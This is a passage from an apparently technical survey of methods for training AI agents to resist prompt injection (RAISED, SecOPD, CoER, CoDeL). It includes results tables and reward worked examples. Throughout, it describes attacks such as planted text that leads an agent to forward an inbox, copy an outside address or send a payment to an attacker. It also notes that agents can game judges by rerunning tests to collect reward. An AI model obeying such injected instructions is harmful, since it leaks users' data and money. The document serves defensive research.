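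Storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary would take too much space, so RAISED keeps only the teacher's 256 highest probabilities and combines the rest into a single extra outcome, which usually has a probability of about 0.00001.

This example uses made-up numbers and keeps only the top two tokens. The student has just read the poisoned quote B and is about to start a4. The teacher, which saw the clean quote, gave "book" a probability of 0.90, "read" 0.08 and all other tokens combined 0.02. The table shows three possible students. The SFT column assumes "book" is the target.

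| Student | "book" | "read" | Everything else | SFT loss | RAISED loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted by the injection | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 1.204 | 0.957 |
| Close to the teacher | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.128 | 0.003 |
| Nearly certain | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.164 |

For the tempted student, the RAISED loss is

0.90 log(0.90/0.30) + 0.08 log(0.08/0.05) + 0.02 log(0.02/0.65) ≈ 0.957

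Both losses push this student toward booking. SFT keeps pushing until the probability of "book" reaches 1, while RAISED's loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher's uncertainty, which helps explain the low drift. RAISED's loss ignores how the student divides probability within "everything else", so here the whole 0.03 could be on "forward". With 256 tokens and a tiny remainder, this omission is negligible.

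### RAISED on three models

Dhouib and colleagues trained Gemma, Nemotron and Qwen3.8-27B three times each and averaged the results. They also applied Meta-SecAlign's recipe, labeled "single-turn DPO" in the table, to the same models.

| Model and training | AgentDojo benign utility | AgentDojo utility under attack | AgentDojo ASR | AgentDyn benign utility | AgentDyn utility under attack | AgentDyn ASR |
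|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, untrained | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 55.5% | 53.4% |
| + single-turn DPO | 77.3% | 74.8% | 1.1% | 45.6% | 46.2% | 1.0% |
| + RAISED | 83.5% | 80.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 55.5% | 1.6% |
| Nemotron, untrained | 48.5% | 39.9% | 11.7% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 17.6% |
| + single-turn DPO | 50.2% | 47.7% | 4.0% | 22.2% | 20.7% | 7.8% |
| + RAISED | 50.2% | 46.4% | 0.5% | 25.0% | 25.4% | 1.9% |
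| Qwen, untrained | 88.7% | 80.0% | 5.8% | 66.7% | 64.8% | 4.2% |
| + single-turn DPO | 88.7% | 84.2% | 1.9% | 70.0% | 67.0% | 1.5% |
| + RAISED | 87.3% | 84.1% | 0.9% | 68.3% | 65.1% | 0.1% |

If RAISED met its aim exactly, utility under attack would equal the untrained model's benign utility. Nemotron comes within about two points of that level on AgentDojo and reaches it on AgentDyn. Gemma falls short by four points on AgentDojo and six on AgentDyn, and Qwen by about five and two points respectively. ASR is below 2% in every case.

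RAISED's advantage over single-turn DPO depends on the model. On Gemma, the two are equally secure, but RAISED's completion rate is about 14 points higher on AgentDyn's clean tasks, which all require following a helpful instruction. On Nemotron, RAISED's advantage is mainly better security. On Qwen, RAISED has a slightly lower ASR and roughly equal or slightly lower utility. Spotlighting, a prompt that puts markers around tool results and tells the model not to follow instructions inside them, did about as well as RAISED on Qwen. It gave an ASR of 0.9% on AgentDojo and 0.5% on AgentDyn, with higher utility than RAISED on both. The same prompt did not help Gemma, whose ASR rose slightly.

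Dhouib and colleagues gave the single-turn models half as much training as the RAISED models because longer training damaged them. Doubling Nemotron's single-turn training lowered its AgentDojo ASR from 4.0% to 0.7%, close to the RAISED model's, but the share of short programming problems it solved fell from 64.6% to 13.4%. Nemotron solved 67.8% of these problems before any of this training and 66.2% after RAISED.

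### The loss and the data

RAISED changes both the loss and the training data, so the comparison above can't show which one helps. Dhouib and colleagues therefore varied one at a time in further experiments on Gemma. In place of RAISED's own runs, they used Glaive, a public collection of synthetic tool-use conversations, and planted an instruction from one conversation in a tool result from another.

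| Training runs | Loss | AgentDojo benign utility | AgentDojo ASR | AgentDyn benign utility | AgentDyn ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 84.5% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| Glaive | SFT | 73.2% | 0.5% | 17.5% | 1.5% |
| Glaive | DPO | 79.1% | 1.8% | 48.6% | 2.3% |
| Glaive | RAISED's | 80.1% | 1.1% | 55.5% | 2.1% |
| RAISED's | DPO | 82.2% | 1.0% | 55.6% | 1.6% |
| RAISED's | RAISED's | 83.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

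All five trained models are about equally secure, so the choice of loss and training data mostly affects utility, and the data matter at least as much as the loss. Replacing DPO with RAISED's loss raises utility by about one point on AgentDojo, or one task in 97, and by four to seven points on AgentDyn. Replacing Glaive with RAISED's runs raises it by about three points on AgentDojo and four to seven on AgentDyn.

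The benefit of the data seems to come from the helpful instructions. When Dhouib and colleagues stopped steering the model toward particular kinds of task but kept the rest of the pipeline the same, utility fell to 80.8% on AgentDojo and 56.7% on AgentDyn, hardly better than with Glaive.

With SFT, the model completes about 10 AgentDyn tasks instead of 37. But the table has no row for SFT on RAISED's runs, which the defended model wrote itself. In Meta-SecAlign's experiments, training on another model's replies did much more harm than training on self-written ones, so part of the drop here may come from imitating another model's text.

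These experiments also nearly provide the missing comparison between single-turn examples and full runs. Using DPO throughout, Gemma completed 45.6% of AgentDyn's clean tasks after single-turn training, 48.6% after training on Glaive's tool-use runs and 55.6% after training on RAISED's. Moving to tool-use runs added only 3 percentage points, while including helpful instructions added another 7. None of the three models was clearly more secure than the others. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the single-turn model also used a different input format.

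### SecOPD and token-level feedback

In RAISED, the student learns from text the teacher wrote. SecOPD, a method by Peng and colleagues, instead has the student write its own reply and uses the teacher to score it. This is called on-policy distillation, because the text comes from the model (or "policy") being trained. SecOPD uses about 19,000 examples from the same single-turn instruction dataset as Meta-SecAlign, and they contain no tool calls.

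The student reads an injected input and writes a reply, including its reasoning. The original model then reads the clean input followed by the same reply, and assigns a probability to each token in it. The feedback for token z_t, called its advantage, is

A_t = log π0(z_t | clean input, earlier tokens) − log πθ(z_t | injected input, earlier tokens)

where π0 is the original model and πθ the student. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. No judge has to decide whether the attack succeeded.

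SecOPD is meant for replies that do both the user's task and the injected one. In the earlier example, the user asks for an omelette recipe and the data also contain a planted question about yoga. Suppose the student writes the recipe and adds, "Yoga began in India." With made-up probabilities, the feedback on some of the reply's tokens might be as follows.

| Token | Student, injected input | Teacher, clean input | Advantage |
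|---|---|---|---|
| "eggs" | 0.60 | 0.62 | +0.03 |
| "hot" | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.11 |
| "Yoga" | 0.70 | 0.0001 | −8.85 |
| "began" | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.69 |
| "India" | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.06 |

The recipe receives almost no penalty, but the word that begins the attacker's task receives a heavy one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) would give the whole reply one score, penalizing the recipe along with the yoga. In DPO, the reply would fit neither the preferred nor the rejected side of a pair.

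The penalty shrinks quickly after "Yoga", because the teacher's context then includes that word too, which makes a sentence about yoga likely. This hardly matters here, since a model that never starts the sentence won't finish it, but it could matter more in longer outputs. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) studies on-policy distillation on problems the student gets wrong, and warns that a teacher given a mistaken step may reinforce the mistake. In its experiments, the student moved closer to the teacher in training while its accuracy on new problems fell.

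The feedback also mostly discourages the student's choices. The advantage, averaged over the tokens the student might choose, is never positive, because it equals minus the KL divergence from student to teacher. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) recommends comparing the two models on several tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability, not only on the one the student wrote.

Hong and colleagues tested this choice in their defense for images and audio, which also uses a teacher that doesn't see the injection. No attack fully succeeded in either version. The model answered 60.1% of attacked audio questions and 54.1% of attacked image questions correctly with whole distributions, compared with 53.1% and 44.1% with only the sampled token. SecOPD did better than that in the same paper's main comparison, so the drop isn't inevitable.

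### SecOPD against a trained attacker

Peng and colleagues applied SecOPD, Meta-SecAlign and GRPO to Qwen3.6-27B. They attacked each model with PISmith, which trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning against one target. The test used 1,024 single-turn text tasks from the SEP benchmark. The attacker had ten tries at each task, and the attack counted as successful if any of them worked. They also ran AgentDojo with its fixed attack.

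| Model | SEP ASR, trained attacker | AgentDojo ASR | AgentDojo benign utility | AgentDojo utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 97.9% | 26.7% | 92.8% | 74.0% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 94.0% | 5.5% | 92.8% | 90.7% |
| GRPO | 61.2% | 0.7% | 82.5% | 79.2% |
| SecOPD | 9.0% | 4.7% | 90.7% | 79.8% |

On SEP, Meta-SecAlign gave almost no protection against an attacker trained against it, while SecOPD stopped more than 90% of attacks. The two learned from the same kind of data, so their different loss functions probably explain most of the gap. The comparison with GRPO is less controlled because GRPO's training data contained a larger share of attacks that imitate a finished reply.

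The AgentDojo results are much less favorable to SecOPD. Its ASR is only 0.8 points lower than Meta-SecAlign's, or about seven runs in 949. That gap is well within the variation between papers, since Chen and colleagues measured an ASR of 2.2% for Meta-SecAlign on the same base model. But SecOPD completed only 79.8% of the attacked tasks, compared with 90.7% for Meta-SecAlign, a difference of about 100 runs. In the Slack environment, SecOPD completed 90.5% of clean tasks but only 50.5% of attacked ones, and 24.8% of attacks succeeded.

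By RAISED's standard, SecOPD is still about 13 points short of the original model's 92.8%. One possible reason is that its training included no tool calls. Injected text may disrupt its work mid-task even when it doesn't follow the injected instructions. Peng and colleagues did not test SecOPD on AgentDyn.

Neither project reports a figure for how an agent performs against a trained attacker. Peng and colleagues ran PISmith only on SEP. Dhouib and colleagues tried it on their models, but in most cases the attacker never succeeded during training and so had nothing to learn from. They rightly don't count this as robustness, because a better attacker might have succeeded. They limit their claims to fixed attacks.

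### Stored runs or the student's own output

RAISED uses stored runs, so training needs no working environment. The teacher processes the 10,000 runs once, which took under an hour on eight parallel workers, and the saved probabilities fill about 15 GB. But like a model trained on edited recordings, the student isn't trained to recover after it has started to follow an injection.

In SecOPD, the student encounters its own mistakes, but only within a single reply. An agent would also have to handle mistakes from earlier steps. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (Gao, Zou and Marttinen, 2026) studied this difference in agent tasks without injections. The teacher was a copy of the student with extra written guidance on how to solve the task. The experiments varied which model took the earlier steps in a run and, separately, which wrote the current action. In every case, the student learned to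 match the teacher's predictions for that action. The table shows success rates for Qwen3-8B on four benchmarks.

| Earlier steps by | Current action by | ToolQA | OfficeBench | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Teacher | 81.7% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 70.2% |
| Student | Teacher | 81.1% | 74.8% | 71.7% | 73.3% |
| Teacher | Student | 79.8% | 71.7% | 69.3% | 69.1% |
| Student | Student | 74.5% | 65.9% | 60.8% | 58.9% |

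RAISED is the top row. The bottom row is the most direct extension of SecOPD to agents, in which the student writes everything. This arrangement did worst for all three models on all four benchmarks. The best arrangement was usually to let the student act up to some point, then have the teacher write the next action.

Gao and colleagues' reasons would probably apply to injections too. At least 83% of the student's histories contained an uncorrected mistake, compared with 19% or fewer of the teacher's, so the teacher had far more to correct in the student's. But it could correct a mistake only if enough of the action was left for it to write. For Qwen3-8B, 80% of the teacher's actions were appropriate when it wrote the whole action, compared with 56% when it had to finish one that the student had half written. Text written entirely by the student was still useful in small amounts. For Qwen3-14B,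 an equal mix of all four arrangements beat the best single one by 0.5 to 3.3 points.

RAISED's environments are executable, so a developer could try the second row with injections. But if the student forwards the inbox at a4, removing the planted request from s3 leaves the forwarding in the history. The history would then show the teacher forwarding the inbox for no apparent reason, and the teacher might continue without comment or treat the forwarding as part of the job. To get a useful correction, the developer might have to tell the teacher about the attack, as Google DeepMind did when it generated new targets for Gemini.

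### What the student inherits

If the original model picks the wrong tool, plans badly or makes things up on a clean run, both methods teach the student to do the same on an injected one. Dhouib and colleagues say that the quality of the teacher limits the quality of the defended model. Nemotron completes only a quarter of AgentDyn's clean tasks, so a student that copied it perfectly would complete a quarter of the attacked ones.

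RAISED eases this limit by discarding runs in which the model failed. Training on the successful runs could make an agent slightly better than its teacher, and Gemma did improve from 55.9% to 61.5% on WorkBench, a test of office tasks. Dhouib and colleagues suggest that practice on multi-step runs may explain the gain, but this is doubtful because Gemma reached 66.0% after single-turn DPO, which involved no such practice.

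As with edited recordings, the student also learns not to mention attacks. Peng and colleagues note that SecOPD's reasoning proceeds as if there had been no injection, which could make attacks harder to detect by monitoring the reasoning.

Both methods also need a clean version of the text, which is easy to produce when the attacker's words are a separate addition. Hong and colleagues point out that planted text may overlap with content the user needs, so that removing the planted text damages that content. False information raises a further problem. A developer could plant the false claim that hotel A has closed, delete it for the teacher, and train the student to book hotel A regardless. But an honest hotel might post the same sentence, and a student trained this way would then try to book a hotel that has closed.

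## Credit for the intermediate steps of a run

A check on the final state gives one score for a whole run, although a mistake happens at a particular step. In the delayed attack from earlier, quote B contains a request to cc an outside address on the message to Dana, and the agent obeys at a7, four actions after reading it. The run fails even though the agent's other seven actions are right.

Credit assignment means working out which actions a score like this should make more or less likely. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on the problem. The agent runs it covers last from 10 to more than 100 turns. When each run gets only one score, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct calls after it.

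### Rewards for a whole run

Mou and colleagues train ToolHazard's agents with the reward

R = R_task − R_injected

where each term is the score on that task. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, train an agent and an attacker against each other, and give the agent 1.0 for completing the user's task safely, −0.2 if neither task gets done, and −1.0 if the attack succeeds. The table applies both rewards to the original attack on the inbox, with each task scored as either done or not done.

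| Hotel run | ToolHazard | CoER |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the booking, forwards nothing | 1 | 1.0 |
| Stops early, forwards nothing | 0 | −0.2 |
| Completes the booking and forwards the inbox | 0 | −1.0 |
| Forwards the inbox, no completed booking | −1 | −1.0 |

ToolHazard's reward gives the same score to a harmless early stop and a run that completed both the user's task and the attacker's. CoER's reward separates them, but once an attack has succeeded, it gives the agent nothing for finishing the user's task. ToolHazard's actual scores are fractions, which can break the tie. An agent that books the room but never writes to Dana might score 0.5, more than one that does everything including the attacker's task.

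Mou and colleagues argue that ToolHazard's reward doesn't encourage refusal, because an agent that does nothing fails the user's task. The argument holds up, and it is strengthened by the reward giving a hijacked run the same score as an unfinished task. Suppose that carrying on leads to a hijack with probability p and otherwise to safe completion, and that a hijacked agent still finishes the booking. Under ToolHazard's reward, carrying on scores 1 − p on average, so stopping never scores higher. Under CoER's, carrying on scores 1 − 2p, and stopping scores higher once p exceeds 60%. The drawback of ToolHazard's reward is that it encourages the agent to carry on by treating a leaked inbox as no worse than an unbooked room.

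CoER's average reward can also be written in terms of the usual measures:

E[R] = 1.2 × (safe task completion) − 0.8 × ASR − 0.2

For the three made-up agents compared at the start, this gives 0.02 for the agent with no defense, −0.18 for the one that halts and 0.70 for the one that carries on. ToolHazard's reward gives the same agents 0.35, 0.03 and 0.77. The halting agent scores lowest under both, even below the agent with no defense, which forwards the inbox in 40% of runs.

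### The same credit for every token

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, and usually also divides by the standard deviation:

Ai = (Ri − mean) / (standard deviation)

Suppose four hotel runs earn 1, 1, 0 and −1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.83, so the advantages are +0.90, +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. Every token the agent wrote in a run gets that run's advantage. In the last run, the agent searched the inbox and read both quotes before it forwarded anything, but the search tokens get the same −1.51 as the forwarding tokens. *ProAS* (2026) calls this the "dilemma of uniform credit assignment".

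The choice of reward also affects whether the third run scores better for stopping early than for doing both tasks. ToolHazard's reward is −0.30 in either case, while CoER's would be −0.47 for stopping early and −1.00 for doing both.

Uniform credit does less harm than the example suggests. All four runs began by searching the inbox, and their advantages add up to zero, so their effects on the search would cancel if the agent worded it identically each time. Only the bad run contains the forwarding step, so the penalty on that step remains. Given enough runs, a single score per run can therefore be enough to identify the step that matters, however late it comes.

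In practice the wording varies and the groups are small, so the cancellation is incomplete. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) describes the result as noise, because routine turns make the updates more variable without adding expected signal. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) links such coarse credit to unstable training and worse performance on long tasks.

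A successful run can also contain bad steps. Suppose the agent tries to forward the inbox, the call fails, and it then completes the booking. The final state shows no harm, so the run earns full reward and training reinforces the attempt. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) points out the same effect for tool calls that a successful run didn't need.

### What a critic adds

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method, trains a second network alongside the agent. This critic reads the run so far and predicts the final reward. An action gets credit if the prediction rises after it and blame if the prediction falls. CoER uses PPO, with

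δj = rj + V(h(j+1)) − V(hj)

Aj = δj + 0.95 A(j+1)

Here hj is everything the agent has seen before writing token j, V is the critic's prediction, and rj is zero except at the last token, where it equals the final reward. V and A are zero after the last token.

The table applies the first formula to the run with the outside address, treating each action as one unit. The predictions are made up.

| Action | Prediction before | Prediction after | Change |
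|---|---|---|---|
| a3: read quote B, which holds the request | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| a4 to a6: book, read the code, confirm | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| a7: write to Dana, copying the outside address | 0.4 | −0.9 | −1.3 |
| a8: reply to the user | −0.9 | −1.0 (actual reward) | −0.1 |

Most of the blame correctly falls on a7. The second formula passes some of it back to earlier tokens, reducing it by 5% at each one, so about 13% remains 40 tokens earlier. CoER doesn't count tokens in tool results, so a long email between two actions doesn't reduce the blame that reaches the earlier one.

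The −0.2 on a3 is a different kind of mistake, because the agent had to read quote B and couldn't have known what was in it. Over many runs, clean quotes should produce small rises that offset such drops, but each update still includes this noise.

A critic also has to be trained before it is useful. Zhang and colleagues train the agent's critic for 100 updates before letting it influence the agent. *Knowing When to Ask* cites an earlier finding that critics are unreliable at the level of single tokens, and applies its own critic only at the boundaries between segments of a run, of which there are fewer than ten.

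In CoER, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on the same fixed attacks once with PPO and once with GRPO, then tested both models against an adaptive attacker that revises its injections during a run. Safe task completion rose from 39.6% before training to 46.7% with PPO, but fell to 36.9% with GRPO. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 41.3% to 31.0% with PPO and to 39.8% with GRPO. Against fixed attacks, both trained models completed about 68% of tasks safely. The results against the adaptive attacker favor PPO's critic, and GRPO also took seven to eight times as long per training step. But there was only one training run per method, and the GRPO model came from step 50, where its training reward peaked, so the gap may not be typical.

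### CoDeL's repaired runs

CoDeL, by Yang and colleagues, instead scores individual actions. Its first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), uses about 10% clean runs, 50% runs in which the agent resists an injection, and 40% hijacked runs that have been repaired.

Suppose the agent reads the poisoned quote B and forwards the inbox at a4. To repair the run, Yang and colleagues compare it with a clean run of the same task and keep actions a1 to a3, which come before the two runs diverge. They replace a4 with a response in which the agent points out the planted instruction, quotes part of it where possible, declines it, and makes the clean run's next call, which books hotel A. They then append the rest of the clean run, a5 to a8. If the clean run has no further tool call at that point, the replacement is a short final answer.

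The appended steps fit because the replacement makes the same booking as the clean run. However, the replacement also removes the mistake from the data. The model learns what it should have done at a4, but gets no practice in stopping after it has begun to obey the injection.

In a delayed attack, the harmful action might not come until a7. The repair rule still puts the correction at a4, the earliest step where the planted text is in view. The agent therefore practices spotting the request when it arrives, well before the harmful action would occur.

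### Scoring one action at a time

CoDeL then switches to reinforcement learning. It replays a run up to the injection and has the agent write eight candidate next actions. Two language-model judges grade each candidate, one for safety and one for progress on the user's task.

| | Good | Middle | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | +2.00: ignores or declines the injected task | −0.50: unclear | −8.00: carries it out |
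| Progress | +1.20: advances the user's task | −0.15: harmless detour | −2.50: wastes the step |

A malformed action loses another 0.25 or 0.50. A quarter of the prompts contain no injection, and every candidate gets +2.00 for safety on those, so the judge can't penalize normal work by mistaking it for unsafe behavior.

All the candidates continue the same history, so a1 to a3 receive no credit or blame. For simplicity, suppose there are four candidates for a4, of which two book hotel A, one stops with a warning, and one forwards the inbox. GRPO would add up each candidate's points and compare the totals. CoDeL uses a variant called GDPO, which standardizes safety and progress separately within the group and then adds the results. GDPO also rescales the sums across the training batch, but the table omits this step.

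| Candidate for a4 | Safety | Progress | Total | Advantage with GRPO | Advantage with GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book hotel A (twice) | +2.00 | +1.20 | 3.20 | +0.78 | +1.58 |
| Stop with a warning | +2.00 | −2.50 | −0.50 | +0.12 | −0.42 |
| Forward the inbox | −8.00 | −2.50 | −10.50 | −1.67 | −2.73 |

GRPO makes stopping more likely because the −10.50 lowers the group's average below the score for stopping. Training with GDPO makes stopping less likely.

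Yang and colleagues chose the −8.00 by asking how sure the agent should be before it declines. If an instruction is an attack with probability p, acting on it earns 3.20(1 − p) − 10.50p on average, while declining and stopping earns −0.50. The two are equal at

p = 3.70 / 13.70 ≈ 27%

A penalty of −5 would raise this threshold to 35%, and −12 would lower it to 21%.

However, GDPO removes most of the effect of these sizes. If six of eight candidates resist the injection and two obey it, their standardized safety scores are +0.58 and −1.73 whether the penalty for obeying is 5, 8 or 12 points. The size matters only when a group also contains an "unclear" grade. Yang and colleagues note that only the relative ranking within a group counts, so the 27% describes the scores but probably not the trained agent.

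Another concern is that the progress judge is instructed to class any action that carries out instructions found inside a tool result as a wasted step. Read literally, this includes a5, where the agent follows the notice in s4 and fetches the hotel's code. The judge is also given the next step of a correct run, which may prevent this error. Yang and colleagues did not test CoDeL on AgentDyn, where every task includes steps like a5.

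### Searching for attacks that act late

CoDeL measures how long an attack lies dormant. Its latency is

Λ = t_dev − t_inj

where t_inj is the turn at which the planted text appears and t_dev the turn at which the agent first acts on it. Dividing by the length of the clean or the attacked run, whichever is longer, gives a value between 0 and 1. In an eight-action hotel run with the request in s3, forwarding the inbox at a4 has a latency of 1, or 0.125 after division. Copying the outside address at a7 has a latency of 4, or 0.5.

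A language model, GLM-5.2, writes the attacks, and a tree search decides which ones to develop. The tree for each task branches first by the turn of the injection, then by the method of attack, then by the exact text. The search prefers branches with a high value of

(share of attacks that succeed) × (their average latency)

plus a bonus for branches it has rarely tried. An attack that works half the time with a latency of 0.5 scores 0.25, twice as much as one that always works but acts at once in the hotel run. The search starts from 20 hand-written patterns and tries 15 attacks per task in each round. It keeps its trees between rounds, so methods that the agent has learned to resist gradually lose priority.

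In one attack it found, a landlord's notice contains a genuine request to change a standing order. The planted text is worded as a correction to the notice and includes an instruction to send a small extra payment to the attacker after the change. The agent has to complete the legitimate step first, and the payment looks like part of the same task.

CoDeL also uses latency in the training updates, multiplying each advantage by 1 + 1.5 × (latency after division). The step therefore counts 1.75 times as much when the attack acts at a7 and 1.19 times as much when it acts at a4.

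This design grades the action right after the injection, but the harm in a delayed attack comes later. An agent that books hotel A at a4 and then copies in the outside address at a7 would get full credit for the booking. Yang and colleagues do not explain how grading a4 teaches the agent to behave differently at a7. One possibility is that the repaired runs and some of the candidates contain a written warning about the injection as soon as it appears, and that this warning stays in the context. A check on the final state would catch the extra recipient whenever the agent added it.

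### CoDeL's results

Yang and colleagues trained two models and tested them on AgentDojo tasks with held-out user requests. They define utility under attack as completing the task while resisting the attack. They also retrained other defenses, including Meta-SecAlign, on the same data.

| Model and training | ASR | Benign utility | Safe task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 36.4% | 63.2% | 43.2% |
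| + Meta-SecAlign | 6.8% | 45.6% | 60.2% |
| + CoDeL | 4.2% | 77.9% | 83.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 18.9% | 72.7% | 67.9% |
| + Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 45.6% | 61.0% |
| + CoDeL | 5.1% | 81.9% | 79.7% |

CoDeL completes far more tasks than Meta-SecAlign, which is about as secure overall and more secure on Llama. For Qwen, CoDeL also lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on InjecAgent from 22.1% to 1.0%. On two sets of attacks that adapt to the defense, CoDeL's ASR was 8.1% on AutoDojo and 12.4% on ASPI, compared with 18.9% and 17.5% for Meta-SecAlign.

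These results are not comparable with most AgentDojo scores. CoDeL trained on tasks from AgentDojo's own environments, unlike most other methods. A language model, rather than AgentDojo's programs, also ran the tools and judged the outcomes. In a check against human labels, this judge missed 3 of 40 successful attacks and wrongly counted 2 of 40 failed ones as successes. Judging errors could explain a difference between 4% and 7%, but not the fall from 36% to 4%.

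Yang and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time, using Qwen.

| Version | ASR | Benign utility | Safe task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 14.4% | 45.6% | 41.9% |
| GRPO in place of GDPO | 11.0% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Fixed attacks in place of the search | 9.7% | 70.4% | 76.2% |
| Search ignores latency | 7.0% | 75.2% | 80.6% |
| Updates not weighted by latency | 7.6% | 73.7% | 82.2% |
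| No safety reward | 23.7% | 64.7% | 40.7% |
| No progress reward | 11.9% | 57.4% | 49.2% |
| Full method | 4.2% | 77.9% | 83.1% |

SFT alone lowered both measures of completed tasks, so all of the gain in them comes from reinforcement learning. Without the progress reward, safe task completion falls from 83.1% to 49.2%, as one would expect if an agent gets a full safety score for stopping.

ASR also rises without the progress reward, probably because the progress judge counts obeying an injection as a wasted step and so lowers the score for hijacks too. The rewards overlap, although Yang and colleagues describe them as independent.

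Without the safety reward, ASR is 23.7%, compared with 14.4% after SFT alone. Rewarding only progress made the agent easier to hijack, much as clean training did for ToolHazard's smaller model. The latency measures have smaller effects, about three points each, which are only suggestive given how many judging errors the test has.

### Freezing the attacker or the agent

Yang and colleagues also ran the training loop with one side held fixed. When both sides learned, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 29.4% to 3.2% over ten rounds. That drop alone could mean either that the agent resisted attacks well or that the search had stopped finding new ones.

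The search found better attacks against a frozen agent, raising ASR from 27.3% to 66.2%. ASR leveled off at about 51% when the search ignored latency, so preferring late attacks helped it find more successful ones, even though this preference sometimes ranks a less reliable attack above a more reliable one.

With the attacks frozen, ASR on the training attacks fell from 40.4% to 4.5% in three rounds and eventually to zero. On the held-out tasks, however, the agent trained this way had an ASR of 9.7%, more than twice that of the agent trained against the search.

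The attacks from the frozen-agent run became LatentDojo, a test set of 132 attack scenarios. PIGuard, a filter that scans tool results, let through 26.3% of the fastest-acting attacks and 42.1% of the slowest. Of the four defenses tested, CoDeL had the lowest attack success rate at every latency.

### Who labels the steps

CoDeL's rewards depend on its judges. Yang and colleagues had three people label 80 examples per judge for each benchmark, and the safety and progress judges' labels matched theirs 90% to 94% of the time on most sets and 95% at best. On AgentDojo, the safety judge correctly identified 31 of 34 steps that obeyed an injection. If it marks one of the other three as safe, that step receives a reward of +2.00 instead of -8.00.

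The turn at which a hijack begins is less certain. A judge compares the attacked run with a clean one and picks the first action that only the injection can explain. Yang and colleagues report 100% consistency for these turns, but by consistency they mean that each turn was feasible. They do not report how often people would have chosen the same one.

*AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) provides a larger set of labeled steps. It labels each of the 71,024 steps in 12,536 synthetic runs as benign, hijacked, the entry point of a successful injection, or the entry point of a failed one. Reading quote B would therefore be labeled an injection point rather than a hijacked step, which avoids the critic's mistake at a3.

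The 5,536 hijacked runs follow three patterns. In 3,136 of them, every step after the injection serves the attacker. In 1,500, the agent obeys for one or two steps, notices and returns to the user's task. In the other 900, the agent takes a single harmful action in the middle of otherwise normal work, like the agent that copies an outside address at a7.

Llama-3.3-70B wrote each run, including its step labels and tool results, to a prescribed pattern. A program then rejected runs that used a tool from outside the domain or broke the basic order of labels. A manual audit of 1,200 runs found 99.6% of them correctly labeled. With an early draft of the instructions, the model had labeled fewer than one in ten hijacked runs correctly.

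The same Llama model also reviewed the finished runs, but did so very badly. It rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 harmless runs in AgentDrift that contain suspicious-looking content, such as a colleague's request to forward a report to the company's own audit address. It also rejected over 96% of the runs in which the hijack lasted to the end, often for supposed errors in label order that a program showed did not exist.

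CoDeL's judges may do better because their task is easier. They grade one action at a time, and they see the planted text, the attacker's goal and a clean run of the same task. A developer who plants the injection can always supply this information. But the validation of CoDeL's judges had no separate category for harmless steps that look like attacks, the kind of step on which AgentDrift's reviewer failed.

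AgentDrift is meant for detecting hijacks, but 1,500 of its runs also show a recovery, which edited recordings lack. A developer could train an agent on the recovery steps and leave the hijacked steps out of the loss. The data would need care, because nearly 29% of the injected tool results name an address at the same made-up domain, and in most runs the injection arrives at the second or third step. In four of the five subject areas, the names and companies in a run also largely reveal whether it contains a hijack. No tools ran, so the tool results after a recovery are the model's guesses.

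Late or brief hijacks are also harder to spot. Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained a simple classifier on surface features such as the number of steps and the presence of outside recipients. It caught 88% of the hijacks that lasted to the end, 23% of the delayed ones and 8% of those the agent recovered from. A judge that relied on similar clues would do worst on the runs where credit is hardest to assign.

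### Step rewards against outcome rewards

Step rewards provide more training signal. If all eight attempts at a task end in a hijack, CoER gives each the same reward, −1.0, so GRPO learns nothing from them. A step judge could still give different scores to eight different actions at a4. Step rewards also show which action was wrong, so training needs fewer runs to find it.

Using a judge to score intermediate steps adds a source of error that a program checking the final state doesn't have. Reinforcement learning can make the error worse, because the agent may learn whatever behavior the judge overrates. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) gives an example from ordinary agent training, in which a judge rewards repeated attempts to fix and retest code, so an agent can collect the reward by running the same test command several times. To counter this, the paper adds simple programs that detect such tricks.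 These programs can only subtract points, so the agent can't earn reward by gaming them.

A model that judges attacked runs also reads the injections and could be misled by them, which is why AgentDojo relies on programs. Someone also has to choose how many points each grade is worth, and a carefully chosen number can easily lose its meaning later in the calculation, as the 27% threshold did.

CoDeL's ablations show that safety and progress both need a reward, but not that the reward has to come at each step, because Yang and colleagues did not train a version with the same attacks and a single reward for the whole run. ToolHazard and CoER use whole-run rewards and have no version with step rewards. The three methods also differ in their models, data and attacks, so comparing their scores wouldn't show whether step rewards are necessary.

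An executable environment allows a third option that needs neither a critic nor a judge. A developer can restore the state just before a4, try "book hotel A" and "forward the inbox", let the agent finish each run several times, and compare the final scores. Zhang shows that this gives an unbiased estimate of how much the action mattered, given how the agent behaves afterwards. If something outside the log influenced both the action and the outcome, logs alone may not be enough to tell even whether the action helped or hurt.

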